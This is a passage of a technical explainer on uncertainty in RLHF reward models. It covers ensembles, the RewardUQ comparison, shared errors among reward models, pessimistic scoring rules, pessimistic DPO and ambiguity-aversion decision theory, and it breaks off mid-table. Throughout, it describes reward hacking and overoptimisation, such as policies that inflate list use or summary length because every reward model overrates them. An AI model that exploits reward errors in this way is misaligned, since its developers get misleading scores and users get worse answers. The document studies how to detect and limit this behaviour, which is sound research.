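A reward model's uncertainty can be hard to detect from its accuracy on held-out data. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a team at Google trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

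The reward models agreed much less about which summary was best. When two reward models built on different copies of T5 each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these were probably near ties, but the summary that one model scored highest also got clearly lower scores from reward models built on other copies. The researchers also trained policies by RLHF and used pairs of reward models to rank the policies' outputs. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

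Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will accurately score the outputs of a trained policy. Collecting more comparisons of the old outputs wouldn't help much, so the developer needs annotators to compare the policy's current outputs.

### A reward that the model cannot represent

Suppose that a list of warning signs raises the reward by 1 for users with worrying symptoms and lowers it by 1 for users with ordinary headaches, because it frightens them needlessly. Annotators pick the list 73% of the time in worrying cases and 27% of the time in ordinary ones. A linear model with a single weight for warning signs can't represent this difference. If the two kinds of user are equally common, the best-fitting weight is 0, so the model predicts that annotators pick the list 50% of the time in both cases.

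The standard deviation of that weight is 0.06 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.006 after 100,000, but the weight is still wrong by 1 for every user. Because the model predicts 50% where the real rates are 73% and 27%, its own error appears as inconsistency among annotators.

The same problem occurs outside reward modeling. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), on wind-power forecasting, notes that the posterior may never converge to the truth if the truth lies outside the set of possible models, and that predictions can then be unreliable without showing high uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), on classifiers, observes that this kind of error appears as aleatoric uncertainty in ensembles of overly simple models, and that the problem disappears when the models are expressive enough. In the headache example, one extra feature for warning signs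 combined with worrying symptoms would be enough.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, accept that large neural networks can represent almost any function but argue that they are still biased. Training on limited data requires regularisation, meaning anything that favours simpler or smoother functions, and this biases every model in the same direction. They illustrate this with an ensemble fitted to artificial data that, in one region, had almost no noise but followed a curve that was hard to learn. The networks all missed the curve in a similar way, so the ensemble estimated low epistemic uncertainty and high noise in the one region where its predictions were badly wrong.

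More data from that region should reduce such a bias, because regularisation matters less as data accumulate. But more data would not remove the limits of the Bradley-Terry model, which could not reproduce all the vote shares in the earlier example of three groups of users.

### Estimating the uncertainty of a neural network

Nobody can calculate the full posterior over a network with billions of parameters. *RewardUQ* compares four approximations, all of which start from a trained language model.

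The kind of ensemble that needs the least compute leaves the language model frozen and trains several small networks, or heads, that each turn the model's final internal state into a score. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads. The average of the scores is the reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. Because all the heads use the same features from the frozen model, the standard deviation doesn't measure uncertainty about those features.

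In an ensemble of adapters, each member has its own linear head and its own low-rank adapter, a compact set of changes to the language model's weights. Members can therefore learn different features, though they all start from the same language model. Training adapters takes more compute than training heads. *RewardUQ* uses an ensemble of eight adapters.

Dropout needs only one trained model. *RewardUQ* applies it to a policy trained with DPO, whose implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The method calculates the reward 20 times, each time setting a random selection of the numbers in the final internal state to zero, and uses the standard deviation of these rewards as the uncertainty estimate. The result depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. For a simple linear head, the variance would depend on that rate, the features and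 the head's weights, but not directly on the number of comparisons used to train the head.

The fourth method is the Laplace approximation for a linear head on a frozen model, which gives the formula $u(z)$. It counts comparisons directly but treats the features as given. (Heads that learn to predict a variance for each reward are a different tool, because in *RewardUQ*'s terms they estimate aleatoric uncertainty.)

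The spread of an ensemble can also be much too small, as the two-feature model shows. If one answer in every comparison has both features and the other has neither, each training step changes the two weights by equal amounts, so the difference between them never changes. The posterior standard deviation of that difference is 1.41, but if all the ensemble's members start near zero, each will give the two features nearly equal weights, and the ensemble will show almost no spread. An ordinary penalty on large weights would have the same effect even if the members started far apart. The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* instead allows a penalty on each head's distance from its own random starting point. Where the data don't determine the weights, the heads then keep their initial differences, which act as the prior.

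Uncentred scores, by contrast, inflate the estimate of uncertainty, because each member of an ensemble can settle on its own arbitrary zero point. If three members score a pair of answers 2 and 0, 7 and 5, and −3 and −5, they all put the gap at 2, but the standard deviation of each answer's score is 5. Banerjee and colleagues show ten identically configured reward models giving widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. They attribute the variation to small preference datasets and the randomness of short training runs, but differences in the zero point can also produce such variation.

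The penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which *RewardUQ* took from *Helping or Herding?*, removes most of this. It moves all three members' scores towards 1 and −1 without changing the gap between them. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked. Yet the best settings it found included no such penalty for three of the ten language models on which it built head ensembles, perhaps because the pull towards the starting point already limits how far the zero points can drift.

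### How RewardUQ compared the methods

Most earlier teams picked one method and used it without first testing its uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests those estimates. The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, then also trained it on sets of about 77,000 and 273,000. They tested the results on RewardBench. They started from the general-purpose Qwen 3 models, which have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the Skywork reward models, which are versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on around 26 million comparisons. They ran the adapter and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, to limit the computation required.

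To rank the methods they combined accuracy and confidence in one score. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of those in which the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. The score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

A model that gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and makes 4 confident mistakes scores 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that is confident about every pair scores higher, at 0.40, even though it gives no information about its uncertainty. One that is right 90% of the time and always confident scores 0.62. A model can therefore rank higher through better predictions alone, which is a weakness of the score. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs.

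The Laplace method did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better on top of a Skywork reward model than on a general-purpose one, where the adapter and dropout methods outperformed them. This makes sense, because a head can use only the frozen model's features. But the Skywork models had also already been trained on some 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains, so part of the apparent effect of initialisation comes from more labels. The formula for $u(z)$ doesn't count those earlier labels.

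To measure calibration, the researchers grouped predictions by their stated probability and compared it with how often the predicted answer was the preferred one. The average difference was below 0.1 for the two model sizes they examined most closely, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and typically below 0.1 elsewhere. They also measured the error in the upper and lower bounds on each probability. This error was below 0.01 for those two sizes and typically below 0.04 overall, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest general-purpose model.

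There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. The bounds incur an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have zero error. The researchers had also discarded settings with poor calibration on UltraFeedback before running the final tests. And an average over many pairs can hide overconfidence about some kinds of answer and underconfidence about others.

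The biggest gap is that *RewardUQ* never uses the reward models it compares to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The researchers left this out on purpose, arguing that the complexity of reinforcement learning would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. That is a reasonable way to isolate the estimates, but RewardBench contains fixed pairs of answers, while training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. It is still unknown whether the methods that rank highest on RewardBench are also the best at identifying those answers.

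### Does the spread track the error?

In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model but had different random final layers and learned from different random halves of the data. Gleave and Irving first tested the ensembles on active learning, in which the model selects the comparisons that annotators label. At each step, the ensemble selected, from 16 unlabelled comparisons, the one on which its members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, it was no more accurate than a model trained on randomly selected comparisons.

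To find out why, they replaced the annotators with a reward model trained on the whole dataset and drew labels at random from its predicted probabilities, so that they could compare each ensemble's predictions with known preference rates. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's actual error was 0.25 with 3 members and at best 0.36 with 42. Measured by the square of the correlation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

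Even ideal error bars would not reach a correlation of 1, because an uncertain estimate is sometimes right, but 0.36 is still low. Yet the ensembles' probabilities were well calibrated overall. A reward model can evidently be well calibrated in the sense that *RewardUQ* measures even when its uncertainty estimates are a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* compared ensembles built from separately pretrained models with ensembles built from a single pretrained model. Separate pretraining gave more diverse members and generally better policies, which supports the suspicion, but it did not solve the problem. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After RLHF against the average of a separately pretrained ensemble,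 about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. Every member rewarded these habits, so a penalty based on disagreement between members would not have discouraged them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what such a spread can and cannot reveal. Suppose that the models' scores are centred, and that model $j$ gives an answer the score $q+c+u_j$. Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all $J$ models share and $u_j$ is the model's own error. If these errors are independent, then

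$$\text{error variance of the average}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected spread between models}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not include the error its models share. If the shared error $c$ and each model's independent error $u$ both have variance 1, the average of four models has an error variance of 1.25, but the expected spread is only 0.75. With a hundred models, the error variance is still 1.01, because averaging does not reduce $c$.

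No analysis of the scores alone can recover $c$. If people valued a list one point more than the developer thought, and the shared error in favour of lists were one point smaller, all the models' scores would be the same. So a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether people like lists or all her reward models overrate them.

A policy that searches harder for high scores finds more of the reward model's errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if these errors are normally distributed with variance $v$, the score of the highest-scoring of $K$ answers exceeds that answer's true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. With $v=1.25$, this limit is 2.9 for 32 answers and 4.2 for 1,000.

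Afrin and Shihab's measurements suggest that models share much of their error. In an audit with models from several families, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. At that level of correlation, adding more models could never raise the equivalent number above about 1.8. These figures may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured error against another learned model. They prove that noise in that reference model is indistinguishable from error shared by all the models being tested.

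On school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, averaging five reward models did help a little. The average picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The test was small, with 120 problems and a language model that got only 3% of its attempts right.

Separating shared error from true quality requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab propose using two independent measures of quality, whose own errors then cancel out of the calculation. Independent measures are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab tried two learned models from different families, the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so on the latter the models tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders. For those prompts, the developer still has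 to ask people. Based on the two-feature model, annotators should compare the same advice with and without the list to learn whether lists deserve their high scores.

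## Pessimism: lowering rewards the model is unsure of

Picking the highest-scoring of several outputs favours those that the reward model overrates. Suppose a policy writes ten equally good answers to the headache question, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answer with the largest error gets the highest score, so a developer who picks it will overestimate its reward by 1.54 on average. The average overestimate rises to 2.51 with 100 answers and 3.24 with 1,000.

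Selection still helps if the answers differ in quality. If their true rewards also have a standard deviation of 1, the top score of ten is on average 2.18 above the mean, but half of that is error. The developer gets an answer 1.09 better than average, while the best of the ten is 1.54 better, so she loses 0.45. Afrin and Shihab prove that the average loss from choosing among $K$ outputs is at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the error. In this example that limit is 4.29, far above the actual loss. They extend the result to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still satisfy the same assumptions given everything the search has found. Policy training is unlikely to meet that condition, because it steers the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

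Training a policy has the same effect as picking the top answer, but on a larger scale. Suppose the reference policy can write a great many equally good answers whose scores have normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, which raises the average error of its answers from zero to $\sigma^2/\beta$. With $\sigma=1$, the policy's answers score too high by an average of 1 point at $\beta=1$ and 4 points at $\beta=0.25$.

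The policy also drifts towards the kinds of answer that the reward model scores least reliably. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are of a familiar kind with exact scores, and half are of an unfamiliar kind with $\sigma=1$. Both kinds are equally good. The errors give the unfamiliar kind an undeserved bonus of $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, because the exponential rewards overrated answers more than it punishes underrated ones. At $\beta=1$ the trained policy writes unfamiliar answers 62% of the time. At $\beta=0.25$ the odds in their favour are about 3,000 to 1. (A reward estimate that a correct prior has already pulled towards the average would not be too high on average.)

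Pessimism counters this drift by subtracting more from scores that are more uncertain. For example, suppose five familiar answers have a known reward of 1, while five unfamiliar ones have a true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. Without a penalty, the highest-scoring answer is an unfamiliar one 84% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score reduces this to 29%, and subtracting two reduces it to 3%. Pessimism can't change a choice among outputs that are all equally uncertain, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

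### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Developers often measure this uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble's scores, and then need a rule for combining the scores into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three such rules. The first takes the mean and ignores the spread, the second takes the minimum, and the third subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the mean.

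*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, published in June 2026, connects the three through the entropic formula,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the members of the ensemble. The formula comes from an imaginary contest. An opponent tries to lower an output's average score by shifting weight towards the members that score it low, and pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original equal ones. The opponent's best choice multiplies each member's weight by $e^{-r/\beta}$, and the resulting average score plus the payment equals $\tilde r$. When $\beta$ is very large, shifting weight costs too much and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, shifting weight costs nothing and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum.

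Suppose eight members of an ensemble score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean score is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| $\beta$ | Opponent's weight on the two low scores | Mean | Entropic value | Mean minus variance/(2$\beta$) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.88 | −2 |
| 1 | 93% | 1.2 | −0.46 | −0.08 | −2 |
| 0.25 | Almost 100% | 1.2 | −1.60 | −3.92 | −2 |

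At $\beta=0.25$, the opponent puts nearly all the weight on the two low scores, lowering the average to −2. The penalty for raising their combined weight from one-fifth to almost one is $0.25\times\ln 5=0.40$, so the entropic value is $-2+0.40=-1.60$.

The variance rule is an approximation to the entropic formula. Expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$ gives the mean, then minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, and then terms that depend on skewness and other details of the distribution. For normally distributed scores those further terms are zero and the variance rule is exact. For the ensemble in the table, the approximation is good at $\beta=4$ but fails at $\beta=0.25$. Its value of −3.92 is below the score of every member, so no weighting of the ten scores could produce it. (Dividing by nine instead of ten when estimating the variance, as *A Unifying Lens* does, would give −4.49.)

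The variance rule also penalises an answer when a few members score it much higher than the rest. If eight members score an answer 0.4 and two score it 4.4, the mean and variance are again 1.2 and 2.56. At $\beta=0.25$ the variance rule gives this answer −3.92 as well, although no member scores it below 0.4. The entropic value is 0.46.

*A Unifying Lens* nevertheless recommends the variance rule as a default, because ensembles usually have between three and ten members, too few to estimate skewness well. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. The exact formula also has problems. A small ensemble may contain no low-scoring member by chance, and a single low score can dominate the result when $\beta$ is small. But the exact formula never gives a value below the lowest score in the ensemble, so it is safer than the variance rule when the two differ greatly.

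The approximation also suggests setting $\lambda$ to $1/(2\beta)$. The penalty is then $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which equals the undeserved bonus that an unfamiliar kind of answer gets from errors. The penalty would therefore bring the odds from 3,000 to 1 back to even. The policy's scores would remain inaccurate, because the policy would still favour overrated answers within the unfamiliar kind.

In practice, developers have used much smaller penalties. Coste and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ in one reinforcement-learning experiment, where their preferred KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply $\lambda=50$. *A Unifying Lens* suggests that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. It also notes that the $\beta$ in the entropic formula need not equal the KL coefficient, because $\beta$ controls caution about the reward, while the KL coefficient controls distance from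 the reference policy.

### Early experiments

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. To measure true quality cheaply, they replaced human annotators with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. The members of each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. The researchers also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators.

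The first test used best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from a policy and returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean overoptimised with flipped labels.

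They then trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The penalty did keep the policy away from answers on which the members disagreed, which supports the proposed explanation.

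However, the setup favoured ensembles. The labels came from one neural network, so the experiment could not reveal errors that reward models share when they learn from human judgments. *Helping or Herding?* used human comparisons and reached a more mixed conclusion. In best-of-$n$ tests on summaries, policies using a single reward model beat the policy before training 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one pretrained model and 90% for one built on five separately pretrained models. These percentages come from a larger reward model trained on the same data, and that model may share some of the smaller models' errors.

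The ensembles behind those two figures took the mean, and the choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. However, taking the minimum or subtracting one standard deviation from the mean helped slightly with the smaller reward models on the summarisation task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging, which makes the estimate more accurate, and little from lowering uncertain scores. Coste and colleagues' best-of-$n$ results with clean labels fit this, because the mean did about as well as the two cautious rules.

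During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the policy's training objective kept improving. This reward hacking happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. A separate language model not trained on the preference data detected more of it than the larger reward model did.

### Pessimistic reward models and policies

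Newer methods make the reward model or the policy itself pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use a single reward model and no explicit measure of uncertainty. They take an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

$$V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

$V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives to the outputs of policy $\pi$, and $\pi_r$ is the policy that draws 64 outputs and returns the one that $r$ scores highest. $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the human comparisons. The first two terms lower the scores of the outputs that currently score highest, relative to typical outputs of the reference policy. The loss, weighted by $\gamma$, penalizes lowering scores that many comparisons support, so the fine-tuning mostly lowers scores that the data leave undetermined. For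 the woman on blood thinners, it would lower the score of untested advice about her medicines before that of the familiar warning signs.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies and reward models with about 1 billion parameters. A language model judged how often the policy's summary was better than one that a person had written. With best-of-64 sampling, the pessimistic reward model raised this win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. They also trained policies by PPO, with and without a KL penalty:

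| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL from reference | Win rate without KL penalty | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. That result was only 0.6 percentage points above ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism could replace the penalty but hardly improved on it. The gain was clearer on film reviews, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary RLHF and 95.0 for DPO. The classifier that supplied these test scores had also labelled the training pairs.

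Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the minimum rule to DPO. They divide the comparisons into separate subsets, train one policy on each, and combine the policies by giving every answer the lowest probability that any of them assigns. They then rescale these values so that they add up to 1. Suppose that two policies give three headache answers these probabilities:

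| | Warning signs | Rest | Herbal remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Policy 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Lower of the two | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Combined policy | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The example leaves out a correction that centres each policy's implicit rewards. To sample from the combined policy, the software draws an answer from Policy 1 and keeps it with a probability equal to the lower probability divided by Policy 1's own, or one-sixth for the herbal remedy. It keeps 65% of draws in this example and draws again after each rejection, so generation takes longer when the policies disagree. For their main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

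They prove that their method competes with any policy whose answers the comparisons cover well, even if other answers are rare in the data. Suppose 99% of the answers in the data are of kind A, 1% are of kind B, and A is better. The guarantee depends on a coverage number, which is the inverse of the share of the data made up of answers the good policy would use. Here it is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding number depends on the rarest answer and is 100, because a few misleading comparisons can make B look best. The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and its bound grows with the square of the number of possible answers. The proof therefore suggests why the method might work but gives no usable figure for a language model.

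In the experiments, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while the ensemble's rose and then stayed level. The table compares the ensemble with two earlier pessimistic versions of DPO, each at its best point in training.

| Starting model | Ensemble | $\chi^2$PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
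| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Two or three policies were enough. For two of the starting models, adding more policies lowered the win rate because each policy had fewer comparisons to learn from.

Banerjee and colleagues proposed in 2025 to vary the strength of the KL penalty instead. Their method multiplies the penalty on each output by the variance $\sigma^2$ of its reward, so the policy can move further from the initial policy on outputs whose reward estimates are more reliable. In their example, a policy initially chooses equally often among three options, and the worst option has the least reliable estimate. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, a policy that ignored the variances ended up worse than the initial policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that used them.

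An experiment with GPT-2 measured this risk by comparing 80 policies trained with the new method, using an ensemble of ten reward models, to 80 trained with ordinary PPO. A larger reward model supplied the true scores. Only 5% of the policies trained with the new method scored below the reference policy, compared with 29% of those trained with PPO. The average scores were 0.34 and 0.31 respectively, a difference within the margin of error. A risk-reducing method should produce fewer bad policies, and training 80 of each kind makes the evidence that this one does unusually direct.

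But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variances. In the published algorithm, ordinary PPO has a KL coefficient of 1, while the new method's coefficient is $\sigma^2$. If the variances average more than 1, the new method also has a stronger KL penalty overall. A fairer baseline would be ordinary PPO with its coefficient set to the average variance.

Their formula for the optimal policy also needs correcting. They give it as proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2))$, which would depend on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. Solving their objective gives

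$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\mu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}-1\Big),$$

where $\mu(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward raises $\mu$ by the same amount and changes nothing. For an output with very high variance, the exponent approaches −1, so the policy produces it about 37% as often as the reference policy does. The method is therefore more pessimistic than it looks, because it makes very uncertain outputs rarer instead of leaving their probability unchanged.

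A developer can also apply a penalty after training, when choosing among finished answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each answer's reward and selects the answer with the highest result. It trains the estimator only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then applies it to harder mathematics and general reasoning tasks. This is a demanding test because a penalty is most useful on unfamiliar outputs, where the uncertainty estimate may be unreliable.

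### Good outputs lost to caution

A penalty that blocks bad unfamiliar answers also blocks good ones. Suppose a familiar answer has a known reward of 1, and an unfamiliar answer has a true reward of 3, which the reward model estimates with an error whose standard deviation is 2. Without a penalty, the developer picks the better answer 84% of the time. Subtracting two standard deviations from the estimate reduces this to 16%. The woman on blood thinners would usually get general advice about headaches, even if the policy could have written a good answer about her medicines. Users with unusual needs lose the most, because annotators have compared the fewest answers for them.

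Combining forms of caution can worsen results. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. The policy trained without the penalty had about ten times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so the penalty had ruled out good summaries as well as bad ones. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that KL penalties are overly pessimistic. It could also mean that the coefficient suited the ordinary reward model but was too high for the pessimistic one.

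The minimum rule also becomes harsher as the ensemble grows. If members' errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 below the true reward. With ten members it is 1.54 below, and with 100 it is 2.51 below. A developer who adds members to improve the estimate therefore also increases the penalty. The entropic formula avoids this because its value converges as members are added.

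*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue with reinforcement learning on their own outputs. It argues that a more conservative first stage, which keeps the policy closer to the reference, can increase reward hacking when the second stage leads the policy to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Developers usually assume that a more conservative first stage makes the second stage safer.

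Pessimism can also prevent a developer from gathering the evidence that would make it unnecessary. If annotators compare only the outputs of a pessimistic policy, they will rarely see the unfamiliar answers that the penalty discourages, and the rewards for those answers will stay uncertain. A developer can avoid this by having annotators compare unfamiliar answers that users never see. To find such answers, Barla and colleagues suggest reversing their method to favour answers on which the policies disagree, but they have not tested this. Gleave and Irving found that selecting comparisons by disagreement did no better than random selection, which is a reason to test the idea before relying on it.

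### When every member makes the same mistake

None of these rules can correct an error that all the ensemble's members share, because a shared error does not add to the spread of their scores. If all ten members score a long list at 2 and its true reward is −2, the mean, the minimum and the entropic value are all 2.

*Helping or Herding?* found another such error in policies trained to write summaries that agreed with the source text. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, and every member of the ensemble rewarded this. Ensembles gave only small improvements on that task. The researchers suggest that members' scores differ for answers close to the boundary between good and bad, but that the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

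Disagreement among ensemble members can also trigger a penalty when their average is fairly accurate. If ten members have independent errors with a variance of 1, their average has an error variance of only 0.1, but Afrin and Shihab's formula gives an expected spread of 0.9. A penalty based on that spread would overstate the average's error variance ninefold. This overstatement is most likely for ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds, because averaging removes much of the error that comes from the seeds.

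A KL penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it gives some protection against errors they share. It discourages a policy from writing lists in half of its answers if the reference policy rarely writes them, even when every reward model scores them highly. This may be why Coste and colleagues got their best results by combining a small KL penalty with a penalty on disagreement. But the KL penalty applies to real improvements as well as shared errors, so it would discourage lists just as much if people liked them.

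## When to use a risk attitude and when to use pessimism

A risk-averse developer and a pessimistic one may both reject a policy whose rewards are widely spread, but for different reasons. Decision theorists have one set of tools for risk aversion, when the chooser knows the odds, and another for pessimism, when the chooser doesn't.

### Known and unknown odds

Expected utility is the standard theory of how someone chooses when she knows the odds. She picks the gamble with the highest average utility $u$, and she is averse to risk if $u$ is concave.

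In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that this theory can't explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays the same prize if it wins.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. No single set of odds justifies both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. A more concave utility function can't explain both choices either, because every bet pays either the prize or nothing. These people dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the odds themselves. In a 2003 draft, Klibanoff and colleagues call the rational case for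 such choices debatable, but think that many people would stand by them on reflection.

One model that allows these choices is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989. The chooser considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. Red then scores 1/3 and black 0, while black or yellow scores 2/3 and red or yellow 1/3, which reproduces both choices. The drawback, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out, is that the set mixes beliefs with attitudes. A larger set could mean that the chooser knows less or that she is more cautious. Taking the minimum score of an ensemble has the same flaw, since adding members makes the rule more pessimistic even if the developer's caution hasn't changed.

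Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate attitude to risk from attitude to ambiguity. In their model, a chooser assigns a weight to each possible set of odds, calculates the expected value of her utility function $u$ under each, applies a second function $\varphi$ to the results, and averages them by weight. The weights describe her beliefs, $u$ her attitude to risk, and $\varphi$ her attitude to ambiguity. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that all 60 unknown balls are black or all are yellow, the prize has a utility of 1, and $\varphi$ is the square root. She then prefers red, valued at $\sqrt{1/3}=0.58$, to black, valued at $\tfrac12\sqrt{2/3}=0.41$. She also prefers black or yellow, at 0.82, to red or yellow, at 0.79. If $\varphi$ were a straight line, she would be indifferent within each pair. As her ambiguity aversion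 increases to infinity, the model approaches maxmin.

### Two attitudes toward one policy

For a policy, the unknown odds correspond to the plausible reward models $\theta$, and the known odds to the probabilities with which the policy writes each output. The smooth model becomes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\varphi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u(r_\theta(x,y))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The inner average runs over outputs with the reward model held fixed, and the outer average runs over reward models. (The developer should centre the scores first, or the arbitrary zero points will look like ambiguity.)

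Many methods instead pool the scores from every output and reward model and apply one curve, which loses the distinction between variation across outputs and disagreement between reward models. Suppose two reward models are equally likely to be right. A varied policy gives each of two answers half the time, and both models score the first answer 2 and the second 0. A disputed policy always gives the same answer, which one model scores 2 and the other 0. The pooled scores are half 2s and half 0s in both cases, so any single curve gives the two policies the same value, as does CVaR applied to the pooled scores. The two-function formula can give them different values. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the sure reward that each developer would consider as good as each policy.

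| Developer dislikes | $u(r)$ | $\varphi(z)$ | Varied policy | Disputed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of spread | $r$ | $z$ | 1 | 1 |
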